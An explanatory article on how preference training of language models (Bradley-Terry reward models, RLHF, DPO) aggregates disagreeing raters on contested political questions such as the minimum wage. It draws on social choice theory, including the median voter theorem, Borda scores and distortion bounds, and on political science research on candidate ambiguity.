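# Where preference-trained language models land on contested political questions, and why

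## How are models trained on preferences, and what counts as a political position?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Companies turn it into a chat assistant by training it further, partly on judgments about which of two answers is better. The judges mostly agree on many requests, but they divide on contested political questions, which split informed people along political lines and can't be settled by facts alone. Training still produces a single model, which will respond in some way when a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Researchers in machine learning, voting theory and political science have studied how models tend to respond to such questions, and how much the judges' disagreement explains those responses.

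The minimum wage is a good test case because the dispute is partly about facts, such as how many jobs would be lost if the minimum rose, and partly about values. Two people who accept the same estimate of job losses can still disagree about whether higher pay for other workers justifies them.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gave the right name and then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gave the name and his dates in office and stopped. Given a question about the minimum wage, a base model might continue with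 an opinion column, a comment thread or more exam questions. Any of these can express a political view, and which view appears depends heavily on the kind of document the prompt resembles.

Post-training covers all training after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). On wage policy, for example, the model learns to set out both sides or to argue for a rise, depending on which the example answers do. SFT provides examples to copy but no signal about which answers are worse.

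Preference optimisation supplies that signal. Suppose the model drafts three replies to the wage question: one in favour of a rise, one against, and one that lists arguments for each. A rater ranks them from best to worst. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, and the team broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons.

A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the winners. The standard recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

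P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for the rater. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the answer in favour of a rise to the answer against, the fitted gap is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if the raters were 60 convinced supporters and 40 convinced opponents, or if all 100 were nearly indifferent and leaned slightly one way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that raters are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a common truth. That assumption is reasonable for people trying to make out the same blurry photograph, but not for people with different politics. When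 raters really do differ, fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote under a rule close to the Borda count.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters in an election usually choose from a fixed list of candidates, whereas raters see a small sample of an unlimited set of possible answers, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated. An answer about the minimum wage may therefore get its score from comparisons on other subjects, in which raters favoured a certain tone or degree of caution. This is consistent with the InstructGPT records, in which controversial topics came up only occasionally. Labellers flagged outputs that expressed an opinion, but such flags were too rare for the team to find reliable differences between models.

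### Turning scores into behaviour

In the last step of the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, the reference model, which is normally the model that came out of SFT. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

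where KL is a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. In the ideal case this has an exact solution: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). The odds between two answers change by a factor of exp(gap/β).

The choice of β can determine whether a trained model mirrors its raters' political views or exaggerates the majority's. Consider again the raters who split 60/40 in favour of a wage rise, and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often. With β at 1, the trained model favours a rise 60% of the time, as the raters do. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the general result for two answers and concludes that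 RLHF "vastly overrepresents the majority preference". The result also depends on the reference model. If it had favoured a rise only once in a thousand answers, the same factor of 58 would lift that to between 5% and 6%, far below the raters' 60%.

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by rearranging the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the best model. An answer's implied reward is β times the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a training objective that works directly on the pairs. It raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against the reference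 model. DPO is simpler than training a separate reward model, but it still assumes one shared scale.

The labels can also come from a language model. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe constitutional AI, in which a language model receives a prompt, two answers and some written principles, and its probability of choosing each answer becomes the training label. This AI feedback moves the political judgment into the principles and the labelling model, which has its own training history. Companies can combine human and AI feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution and lists "preference selection" among the tasks of paid crowd workers.

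Current models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lambert treats this as the newest of three main parts of post-training, after SFT and preference tuning. A question about whether to raise the minimum wage has no checkable answer, so any effect of this stage on political answers has to be indirect.

### What a political position is

A model doesn't need to believe anything to have a political position. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, define a model's ideology as a fairly stable pattern in the positions it expresses. Political scientists similarly infer a legislator's ideology from votes, without access to the legislator's mind. They avoid the word "bias" because it implies a neutral point to measure from, and nobody has a good definition of one. The pattern also depends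 on the prompt. Several of the models they tested took positions when asked to answer as a US voter but refused when asked to answer as a language model.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's position on a topic by how much its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it. The researchers asked a model 50 questions on each of 11 topics and generated five answers to each question. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated the probability of each stance for every answer, and the averages of those estimates are the model's position on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%.

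The three labels support, neutral and oppose are still too few for some purposes, because they don't separate hedging from refusal. A model hedges when it answers without taking a side, for example by setting out the arguments for and against a minimum wage. It refuses when it declines to answer at all. Both responses would be labelled "neutral", even though a user might find a careful two-sided essay more useful than a refusal.

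Slant by emphasis is harder to catch. An answer about the minimum wage might open with the hardship of low-paid workers, describe several studies that found small job losses, and mention employers' concerns in half a sentence at the end. The answer is formally a hedge, but most readers could guess which way it leans. A survey that accepts only "support" or "oppose" cannot detect this kind of slant. Some slant may be unavoidable. Conitzer and colleagues observe that any single answer to a controversial question will omit relevant considerations on one side.

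To compare models with people, political scientists place both on a scale. The usual method starts from a large table of who answered what, and puts those who often answer alike close together. In the United States the main dimension that emerges runs from liberal to conservative. A common version gives each person a point x and each question a cut-point c, where the two answers are equally likely:

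P(conservative answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d(x − c)))

Here d measures how sharply the question separates left from right. Bradley-Terry uses the same curve. The value of x that best fits a person's answers estimates their ideal point, the position on the scale they most prefer. A language model's ideal point is estimated the same way. Its distance from zero depends on which people and questions went into the table, so zero is no more neutral than any other point.

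### Four places a model could land

Suppose five raters prefer minimum wages of $7, $9, $10, $16 and $18 an hour. Their median position is $10, with two raters on each side. Their mean is $12, because the two high figures pull the average up. A model trained on their preferences could recommend either figure. It could instead hedge and name no figure, which might be the lowest common denominator, the answer that the fewest raters object to. Or it could adopt one faction's view and recommend something like $17.

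Theorists have reasons to expect more than one outcome from preference training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that the mathematics of the training loss, as well as deliberate safety tuning, can produce models that feel like "the safe average". *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a contrasting example in which 60% of raters like direct answers, 40% like careful caveats, and training favours directness.

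These outcomes can be hard to tell apart. When opinion is symmetrical, the median and the mean coincide, so no measurement can separate them. When raters form two camps, the median sits inside the larger one. If 60 raters want $15 and 40 want $7, the median is $15 and the mean is $11.80, so a model that sides with the majority will look like one that has found the median. Useful evidence comes from questions where many people hold moderate views, or where the model sides with a clear minority. A model's answers can also average out to the mean without the model ever giving that answer. If it recommends $15 in six conversations out of ten and $7 in the other four, its average is $11.80. A hedge names no wage, but a researcher who codes "neutral" as the midpoint will record it as one.

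### Why a score near the centre is hard to read

The same problem arises when researchers add up answers across many issues. In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) distinguish three ways American voters can score in the middle. They use the example of two survey questions, one on abolishing the minimum wage and one on raising it to $15. A real centrist rejects both, which counts as one liberal answer and one conservative answer, so the score is in the middle. A voter who wants $15 but takes a hard conservative line on abortion can also score in the middle, despite having strong views on both issues. So can someone who answers at random and sometimes supports both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it.

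Fowler and colleagues concluded that many apparent moderates are real centrists. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) dispute this in a reply also titled *Moderates*. The original statistical model lets ideological voters fall anywhere along a line but assigns a single profile to everyone with genuine, unconventional views. It therefore counts many voters with mixed views as ideological, because they lie nearer to the line than to that profile. In a simulated survey of 2,500 people, the model correctly classified voters who were liberal on one set of issues and conservative on another as unconventional, but it classified voters with the reverse pattern as ideological, and often as centrist. The criticism seems right, at least in that a central score alone is weak evidence of central views.

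Both misleading cases occur in language models. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing, which partly cancel in an overall score. The base version of Mistral Nemo answered "support" to every item when that option came first and "oppose" when the order was reversed. Averaging over both orders would make it look perfectly balanced, though its answers carry no political information. The researchers left this model out of their comparison of training stages.

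Aldahoul and colleagues score conservative answers +1 and liberal answers −1, and treat the variance of a model's answers as a measure of inconsistency. But when every answer is +1 or −1, the variance equals one minus the square of the average, so it adds no information to the average. Distinguishing a centrist from a model whose liberal and conservative answers cancel out takes scores for each issue, or questions pitched at different levels. For example, a centrist should reject both a $20 minimum wage and a $5 one, whichever option comes first.

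## Which answer wins when raters disagree?

Raters' choices between pairs of answers resemble a series of two-way votes. If the answers lie on a single political spectrum and a majority decides each vote, the answer at the median position wins, according to the median voter theorem. Training combines the choices by a different rule, so the answer it scores highest can be at the median, at the mean or somewhere else, depending partly on which answers the raters saw.

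### The median voter theorem

The Scottish economist Duncan Black published the theorem in 1948. It applies when the options lie on a single line, such as dollars per hour, and voters have single-peaked preferences. Each voter has an ideal point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, the median voter's ideal point beats any other option in a majority vote between the two, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

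A majority of the five raters who want minimum wages of $7, $9, $10, $16 and $18 will choose $10 over any other figure. The raters at $7, $9 and $10 prefer it to any higher figure, such as $12, because it is closer to what they want. The raters at $10, $16 and $18 prefer it to any lower figure for the same reason. The median answer wins this way with any odd number of raters, because the median rater and everyone on one side of her add up to more than half.

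The winning answer doesn't depend on how far away the other raters are. If the rater at $18 wanted $50 instead, the mean would rise from $12 to $18.40, but $10 would still win every vote.

If raters always prefer the nearer of two options, the theorem also covers lists that leave out the median position. A vote between $9 and $13 splits the raters at $11, the midpoint, and the median rater is always on the larger side. Majority votes therefore rank any list of options as the median rater would. If preference training worked this way, a model trained on ratings from a politically mixed group would favour the available answer the median rater liked best.

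### Training ranks answers by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda score, which is an answer's average win rate against the other answers. The proof covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's politics.

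To follow the derivation, write p(a, b) for the share of comparisons between answers a and b that a wins, and σ(t) for the Bradley-Terry curve 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Fitting the scores r means minimising the following loss, added up over all pairs of answers:

−p(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b, a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the slope with respect to r(a) to zero gives

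sum over the other answers c of [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0

Here σ(r(a) − r(c)) is the win rate that the fitted scores predict for a against c, and p(a, c) is the actual win rate. Training therefore matches each answer's total predicted wins to its total actual wins, but the predicted win rate for every pair can still be wrong, as long as each answer's errors cancel.

The last step uses a short argument from Halpern and colleagues. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(c)) over all the answers c on the list, which is the average win rate the model would predict for an answer with score t. f always rises with t. By the matching condition, f(r(a)) equals a's Borda score, if comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie. The same function applies to every answer, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition to a 1929 paper on scoring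 tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

The result describes an ideal case with unlimited comparisons, where raters see all pairs equally often and training can set each answer's score freely. If an answer wins or loses all its comparisons, training also needs a small penalty on scores far from zero, because that answer's score would otherwise go to positive or negative infinity.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give another way to read the Borda score, as an average of raters' marks. Each rater in effect gives an answer a mark equal to the share of the list that she ranks below it. A rater who finds an answer slightly better than the alternatives therefore gives it the same mark as a rater who thinks it vital. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income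 students. Training marks the information down, even though it is only a small nuisance to most of them and very valuable to the rest.

A simulation tested the theory with answers numbered from 0 to 1. All raters valued an answer below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero, so average satisfaction kept rising all the way to 1. But the learned scores followed the Borda score, which drops from about 0.9 to about 0.45 at 0.8. Training thus scored an answer just below 0.8, which everyone found fairly good, higher than a divisive answer with a higher average value.

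Their test on real data used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs of replies by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, so the two standards acted much like two factions of raters. For each of a set of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the researchers paired a safe reply with a harmful one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply higher for 52.4% of the prompts. A model trained on the harmlessness half did so for 3.7%, and one trained on all the data did so for 25.1%.

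### Five raters and three answers

The Borda winner can differ from the median rater's preferred answer. For example, three raters have their ideal point at 1 on a political scale and two have theirs at 6. The available answers are at 1, 3 and 10, and each rater ranks them from nearest to farthest. The answer at 3 wins the Borda count, which matches the mean ideal point of 3 but not the median of 1.

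| Answer | Win rate against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Answer 1 wins both of its votes by three to two, as the median voter theorem implies. But answer 3 has the highest average win rate, because all five raters prefer it to answer 10, whereas the two raters at 6 prefer answer 10 to answer 1. The fitted scores put answer 3 about 0.31 above answer 1, and answer 1 about 1.24 above answer 10. The model therefore predicts that answer 3 beats answer 1 in 58% of comparisons, when the true figure is 40%. This overestimate is offset by an underestimate for answer 3 against answer 10, where the model predicts 82% and the true figure is 100%.

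If the raters never see answer 10, they compare only answers 1 and 3, and answer 1 wins with 60%, even though no rater's opinion has changed. Adding an extreme answer on the other side, such as −5, would not have helped answer 3, because all five raters prefer both 1 and 3 to it. An extreme answer changes the outcome when some raters prefer it to one leading answer but not to the other.

Which answer wins also depends on how often each one appears in the pool. If the pairs are drawn at random, answer 3 wins only when answer 10 makes up more than a fifth of the pool. In many training runs, the language model itself drafts the pool, and it can word the same answer in many slightly different ways. If it drafts four versions of answer 1 and one each of the others, answer 10 is only one draft in six, and answer 1 wins. Halpern and colleagues list this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a known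 fault of Bradley-Terry training, and suspect that it will matter more as models get better at paraphrasing.

Raters could also exploit the rule. If two of the three raters at 1 falsely reported that they preferred answer 10 to answer 3, answer 3's average would fall to 0.5 and their own favourite would win with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences whenever training works as a Borda count. Paid raters who judge isolated pairs would struggle to coordinate this, but an activist group that knew how a company used its feedback might manage it.

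Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over answers with deeper but narrower support. Answer 3 is broadly acceptable in this sense, since it is nobody's ideal but never comes last. An answer that takes no side could do well for the same reason. But answer 3's broad acceptability helped it only once there was an unpopular answer for it to beat.

### When the mean wins

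So far each rater has chosen the nearer answer every time. Real people are less consistent, especially when two answers seem about equally good, and their inconsistency carries information. Suppose a rater picks a over b with probability σ(s × (u(a) − u(b))), where u is her satisfaction with an answer and s measures how sharply she tells answers apart. When s is small, all the probabilities lie close to one half, where the curve is almost straight:

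σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4

Averaged over raters, a's win rate against b is then about 1/2 + (s/4) × (average satisfaction with a − average satisfaction with b). Every answer faces the same set of rivals, so the Borda score ranks answers by average satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) makes the approximation precise by bounding the win rate between two linear expressions that converge as s shrinks.

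Which position this favours depends on how fast satisfaction falls with distance. Suppose it falls with the square of the distance (quadratic loss). For an answer at position a, the average squared distance to the raters' ideal points equals

(a − mean)² + variance of the ideal points

The variance is the same for every answer, so the answer closest to the mean wins. In the five-rater example, the average squared distances are 10 for answer 1, 6 for answer 3 and 55 for answer 10. Answer 3 now wins whether or not answer 10 is on the list.

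This can happen without extreme noise. If the two raters at 6 almost always choose answer 3 over answer 1, then answer 1 gets a majority only if the three raters at 1 choose it more than about 83% of the time. The assumption about the raters at 6 fits quadratic loss, because they have four times as much at stake in the choice as the raters at 1. People who care less make more mistakes, so strength of feeling affects the count.

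If satisfaction instead falls in proportion to distance, the median wins again. The average distance is 2 for answer 1 and 2.4 for answer 3, and in general the median minimises average distance. A model landing at the mean would therefore be evidence that its raters' choices were noisy and that they minded large gaps disproportionately. Few studies of political answers measure either.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a more general condition under which training ranks answers by average satisfaction. Each rater's departures from the average must be independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. That might hold for raters who differ only in random quirks of taste. It fails in politics, because someone who likes one left-wing answer more than the average rater does will probably like the next one more too. The same paper proves that no method can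 always recover the ranking by average satisfaction, however many such comparisons it uses. It also describes a case in which the majority prefers the answer with the higher average satisfaction in every pair, but training still gets the order wrong.

### More than one political dimension

The median voter theorem assumes that positions can be ordered along a single line. If raters care about both wages and immigration, each rater's ideal point lies on a plane instead, and usually no position beats all others in a majority vote.

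Even with only three raters, every position on the map loses to some other position if the raters' ideal points form a triangle. No position lies on all three of the lines through the triangle's sides, so any position is off at least one of them. Moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to the two raters whose ideal points are on the line, so the new position wins two to one.

In 1967 the political economist Charles Plott worked out the conditions for avoiding this. If the number of voters is odd and one of them is at the candidate position, the rest must pair off so that the members of each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions. A slight shift in one person's views destroys this balance. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that without it, a chain of majority votes can lead from any position to any other, even one far outside the area where the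 voters' ideal points lie, so whoever sets the order of the votes can steer the outcome.

Preference training always produces one list of scores, even when majority preferences form a cycle, and it has no order of votes that someone could manipulate. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of a cycle. A third of the raters rank three answers 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the last third rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 1 then beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with two-thirds of the vote. Each answer has an average win rate of one half, so training gives all three equal scores and leaves the reference model's preferences among them unchanged. If the raters saw some pairs more often than others, the scores would differ, and the sampling would determine which answer scored highest.

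Xiao and colleagues cite a result that even with three raters, a cycle somewhere among the answers becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. There can still be an overall winner, because the cycle may involve only poor answers that a good one beats. American opinion also lines up fairly well along one liberal-conservative dimension, which should make the median more stable on political matters than McKelvey's theorem suggests. But raters also care about tone, length and caution, and each of these adds a dimension. Two answers with the same view of the minimum wage can do very differently because one is better written.

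### How the reference model affects the outcome

An answer's probability after training is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward / β), so the model may still not give the highest-scoring answer. Suppose the reference model gives a left-leaning answer four times as often as a right-leaning one, and the right-leaning answer has a reward 0.7 higher, which corresponds to about 67% of raters preferring it. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the right-leaning answer by exp(1.4), or about 4.1, and the two answers become almost equally likely. With β at 0.1, the factor is exp(7), or about 1,100, so the right-leaning answer becomes roughly 274 times as likely as the left-leaning one and appears more than 99% of the time.

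With β at 1, the factor is only about 2, and the model still gives the left-leaning answer twice as often as the rival. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude that its raters leaned left, even though two-thirds of them preferred the rival. The raters' influence appears in the change from the reference model. Halpern and colleagues state more generally that the answers with the highest Borda scores are the ones whose probabilities grow by the largest factors.

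In the five-rater example, with β at 0.1, the gap of 0.31 between answers 3 and 1 makes answer 3 about 21 times as likely as answer 1 if the reference model gave them equally often. Changing which answers the raters compared could therefore turn a model that nearly always gives the median position into one that nearly always gives the mean.

### Does RLHF serve average satisfaction?

Which position wins may matter less than how satisfied people are with it on average. Gölz and colleagues measure this with a ratio called distortion. They divide the average satisfaction under the best possible model by the average under the trained model, and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the trained model always matches the best possible one, and a distortion of 5 means people could get as little as a fifth of the satisfaction available.

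Satisfaction in their model runs from 0 to 1, and raters choose with the sharpness s introduced above. At s = 5, a rater who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks her favourite 99.3% of the time. If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2, or 2.5 here, even with unlimited data. The proof uses an example in which a small group loves one answer and a large majority mildly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, each answer wins exactly 50% of its comparisons with any other, so the data contain no information about how much the small group stands to gain.

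Leaving the reference model aside, Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion grows at least in proportion to s and at most in proportion to its square. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the upper bound to one proportional to s for the ordinary Borda count, in which every pair counts equally. At s = 5, the new bound is about 5.1, compared with 6.4 before. RLHF's guarantee is thus about half as good as the best achievable one, which comes from maximal lotteries, a rule that chooses among answers at random with carefully set odds.

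Comparisons can hide how strongly raters prefer an answer, even when raters make no mistakes. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example in which the Borda count passes over a compromise. The example uses three kinds of question that a model cannot tell apart, but the same result can occur with three raters. Suppose two raters value answer A at 1, a compromise at 0.9 and answer B at 0, while the third values B at 1, the compromise at 0.5 and A at 0. The compromise has the highest total, 2.3 against 2 for A, yet A wins the Borda count by 4 points to 3 because two raters rank it first. So average win rates do not always favour the middle option, and here they favour A even though the majority who prefer it value the compromise almost as much.

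Gölz and colleagues show that once the reference model is included again, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. Their proof uses three answers. Most people love answer c, mildly like a and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority get something only from b. Almost all the raters' comparisons include c, but the reference model hardly ever produces it, and the limit on moving away from that model keeps c rare. In practice that leaves a and b, and training favors whichever beats c more often.

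When s is 10, a minority of two in 10,000 can decide which answer wins. Answer b beats c in 0.0245% of comparisons because of its few devoted supporters, while a beats c in 0.0223%. Training moves almost all the probability to b, although a would give the population about 500 times as much satisfaction on average. If the two answers in each pair are also correlated, so that some pairings are much more common than others, the distortion has no upper limit for a given s.

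In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argued in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this failure comes from the mismatch in the example and is not inherent in RLHF. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and the later one refines the earlier one as much as it rebuts it. Oko and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly as s × B, where B is the limit, on a logarithmic scale, on how far the frequencies of answers in the comparisons can differ from their frequencies under the reference model. When these frequencies match, RLHF does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. The paper's summary concludes that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences".

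For the classic recipe, Oko and colleagues have the stronger argument, because raters compare drafts from the reference model itself and the two distributions start out matched. The exponential warning applies more to developers who reuse comparisons of another model's answers. Even in the matched case, the guarantee only limits the loss to a multiple of s, and that multiple can be large when raters choose consistently.

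High average satisfaction also doesn't determine where a model lands politically. A model that maximised average satisfaction would sit at the mean of raters' positions if satisfaction fell with the square of distance, and at the median if it fell in proportion to distance. In both cases, its distortion would be 1.

### What a simple reward model cannot represent

The Borda result assumes that training can give each answer any score, but a real reward model has to compute its scores from features of the text. Researchers have most closely studied the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

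Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, describe a case with three answers and a single feature whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward with a positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and one with a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2, so the other four orderings are impossible. If the feature is position on a left-right scale, the reward can only push the model further left or further right, and can never put the centrist answer first, even when every rater prefers it. To reward the centre, the reward model would need another feature, such as distance from the middle or how evenly an answer treats the two sides.

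More features reduce the problem but don't remove it. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear reward trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can fail to score answer a above answer b even when every rater prefers a, which violates Pareto optimality. It can also contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same weights have to fit all the comparisons at once. Some comparisons affect the weights more than others, because there are more of them or because their answers differ more in the features. The reward can therefore contradict a unanimous judgment if that judgment depends on a feature that rarely matters in other comparisons.

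Nasipuri and colleagues also describe later work by Hollender and Kraiczy, who found that the failures persist when the reward is a polynomial of limited degree. Unanimous preferences are preserved if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, but majority preferences can still be violated. The repair by Nasipuri and colleagues adds a small correction to each answer's score, minimizing the total correction needed to satisfy both requirements. These corrections exist only for answers already in the data, so the practical version trades them off against errors in the underlying linear reward. On a dataset with labels from individual raters, it produced 16% fewer violations than standard linear training.

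That comparison suggests the failures occur in real data as well as in constructed examples. It is less clear how much they affect large reward models, which usually learn their features together with the weights and can represent much more complicated judgments. Halpern and colleagues treat the fixed-feature model as a convenient special case, but it seems relevant to political questions when these are rare in the training data.

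### When training does follow the majority

Xiao and colleagues defend standard practice on different grounds. They accept that Bradley-Terry training can pass over a Condorcet winner in general, but point out that most datasets have at most one rater for each pair of answers, so the recorded win rate for a pair is either 0 or 1. An answer that wins every recorded comparison then has the highest possible average, and training ranks it first. Where several raters judge the same pair, a developer can get the same effect by replacing their votes with the majority's choice before training.

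Majority labels change the result of the five-rater example. Answer 1 beats both rivals, answer 3 beats only answer 10, and answer 10 beats neither, so their average win rates become 1, 0.5 and 0. Training now favours answer 1, the median position. Social choice theorists call this method the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce their labels to majority votes in this way, so training could realistically pull those systems towards the median.

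The argument is weaker when each pair has a single rater, because it applies to the winner in the recorded labels, and one person's choice can differ from the majority's. Suppose we draw one rater at random from the group of five, separately for each pair. Answer 1, the median answer, wins both of its contests with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Answer 3 always beats answer 10 and has a 40% chance of beating answer 1, so it is slightly more likely than the median answer to win both of its contests. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle.

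A reward model also learns from many similar prompts. Its training data might include hundreds of pairs in which one answer supports a higher minimum wage and the other opposes it, each labelled by a different person. If the model treats those pairs as alike, it in effect learns from a 60/40 split instead of a single 0 or 1, which brings back the averaging that produced the Borda result. Taking a majority vote on each pair avoids this only if enough people judge the same pair for the vote to reflect the whole group.

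## Does training reward answers that take no side?

Every answer in the five-rater example took a position. In practice, a model's drafts often include one that presents both sides without recommending either, and a rater has to compare it with drafts she agrees with and drafts she doesn't. Political scientists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s, because candidates for office can also decline to say exactly what they would do.

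### When a vague candidate beats a clear one

*The Strategy of Ambiguity* (Shepsle, 1972) treats a vague platform as a lottery. Voters know which positions the candidate might hold and how likely each one is, but not which they will get. Suppose one candidate promises a minimum wage of $10, and a vaguer rival is equally likely to want $7 or $13. The voters are the five people from earlier who want $7, $9, $10, $16 and $18.

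The result depends on how dissatisfaction grows with distance. If it grows with the square of the distance, a voter's expected loss from a lottery is

(distance from the voter to the lottery's average)² + variance of the lottery

Both candidates average $10, so the vague one is worse for every voter by the variance, 9, and loses five votes to none. If dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance, the voters at $9 and $10 still prefer the clear candidate and the other three are indifferent. The vague candidate wins only if dissatisfaction grows more slowly as distance increases. If it grows with the square root of distance, for example, the voters at $7, $16 and $18 prefer the vague candidate, who beats the median position three votes to two.

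Economists call voters of this last kind risk-loving. Shepsle's main result, as Jensen (2007) summarises it in *Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, is that a vague challenger can beat an incumbent at the median if a majority of voters are risk-loving over a stretch of the scale around that point. Callander and Wilson (2008) object that real voters are on average somewhat averse to risk.

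Jensen's own model doesn't assume that voters like risk. It relies on projection, voters' tendency to assume that a politician they like for other reasons also shares their views. Only a vague statement leaves room for this. In the model, a candidate whom nobody dislikes can beat the median position by being vague, even if only a tiny group likes him and every voter dislikes vagueness in itself. Jensen concedes that psychologists had not yet shown convincingly that projection happens. He also describes a 1976 theory by Benjamin Page, in which candidates spend their limited airtime on matters that voters agree about and stay vague on divisive ones, regardless of how voters feel about risk.

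A vague candidate who wins must eventually do something specific, so her voters are betting on what that will be. A rater who picks a two-sided answer from a chatbot makes no such bet, because the answer is all she gets. Shepsle's explanation depends on the bet, so it applies poorly to chatbots. The explanations based on projection and limited airtime apply better, since a user can read her own view into a balanced essay, and a short answer has little room for a disputed point.

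### What experiments on voters found

In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) tested directly how voters respond to vague candidates, a question on which earlier evidence was indirect. Callander and Wilson cite several studies as evidence that voters are risk-averse, but Tomz and Van Houweling read one of them as showing that most voters are neutral about risk. In August 2007 they surveyed 1,001 American adults, who placed themselves on a seven-point scale for how much the government should spend on services. The respondents then chose between a candidate at a single point and one whose position covered three neighbouring points.

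The distance between voter and candidate mattered most. When candidates had no party labels, respondents chose the vague one 4% of the time if the clear one was at least four steps closer to them, and 94% of the time if the vague one was at least four steps closer. Averaged over all the set-ups, they chose the vague candidate exactly half the time.

That average combines different results. When the clear candidate was at the centre of the vague one's range, so that vagueness was the only difference, 32% chose the vague candidate. When the two candidates were on opposite sides of the voter and equally far away, 64% chose the vague one. Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that respondents in the first case took the description of the vague candidate as implied criticism. Raters who compare two drafts might react to a hedge in the same way.

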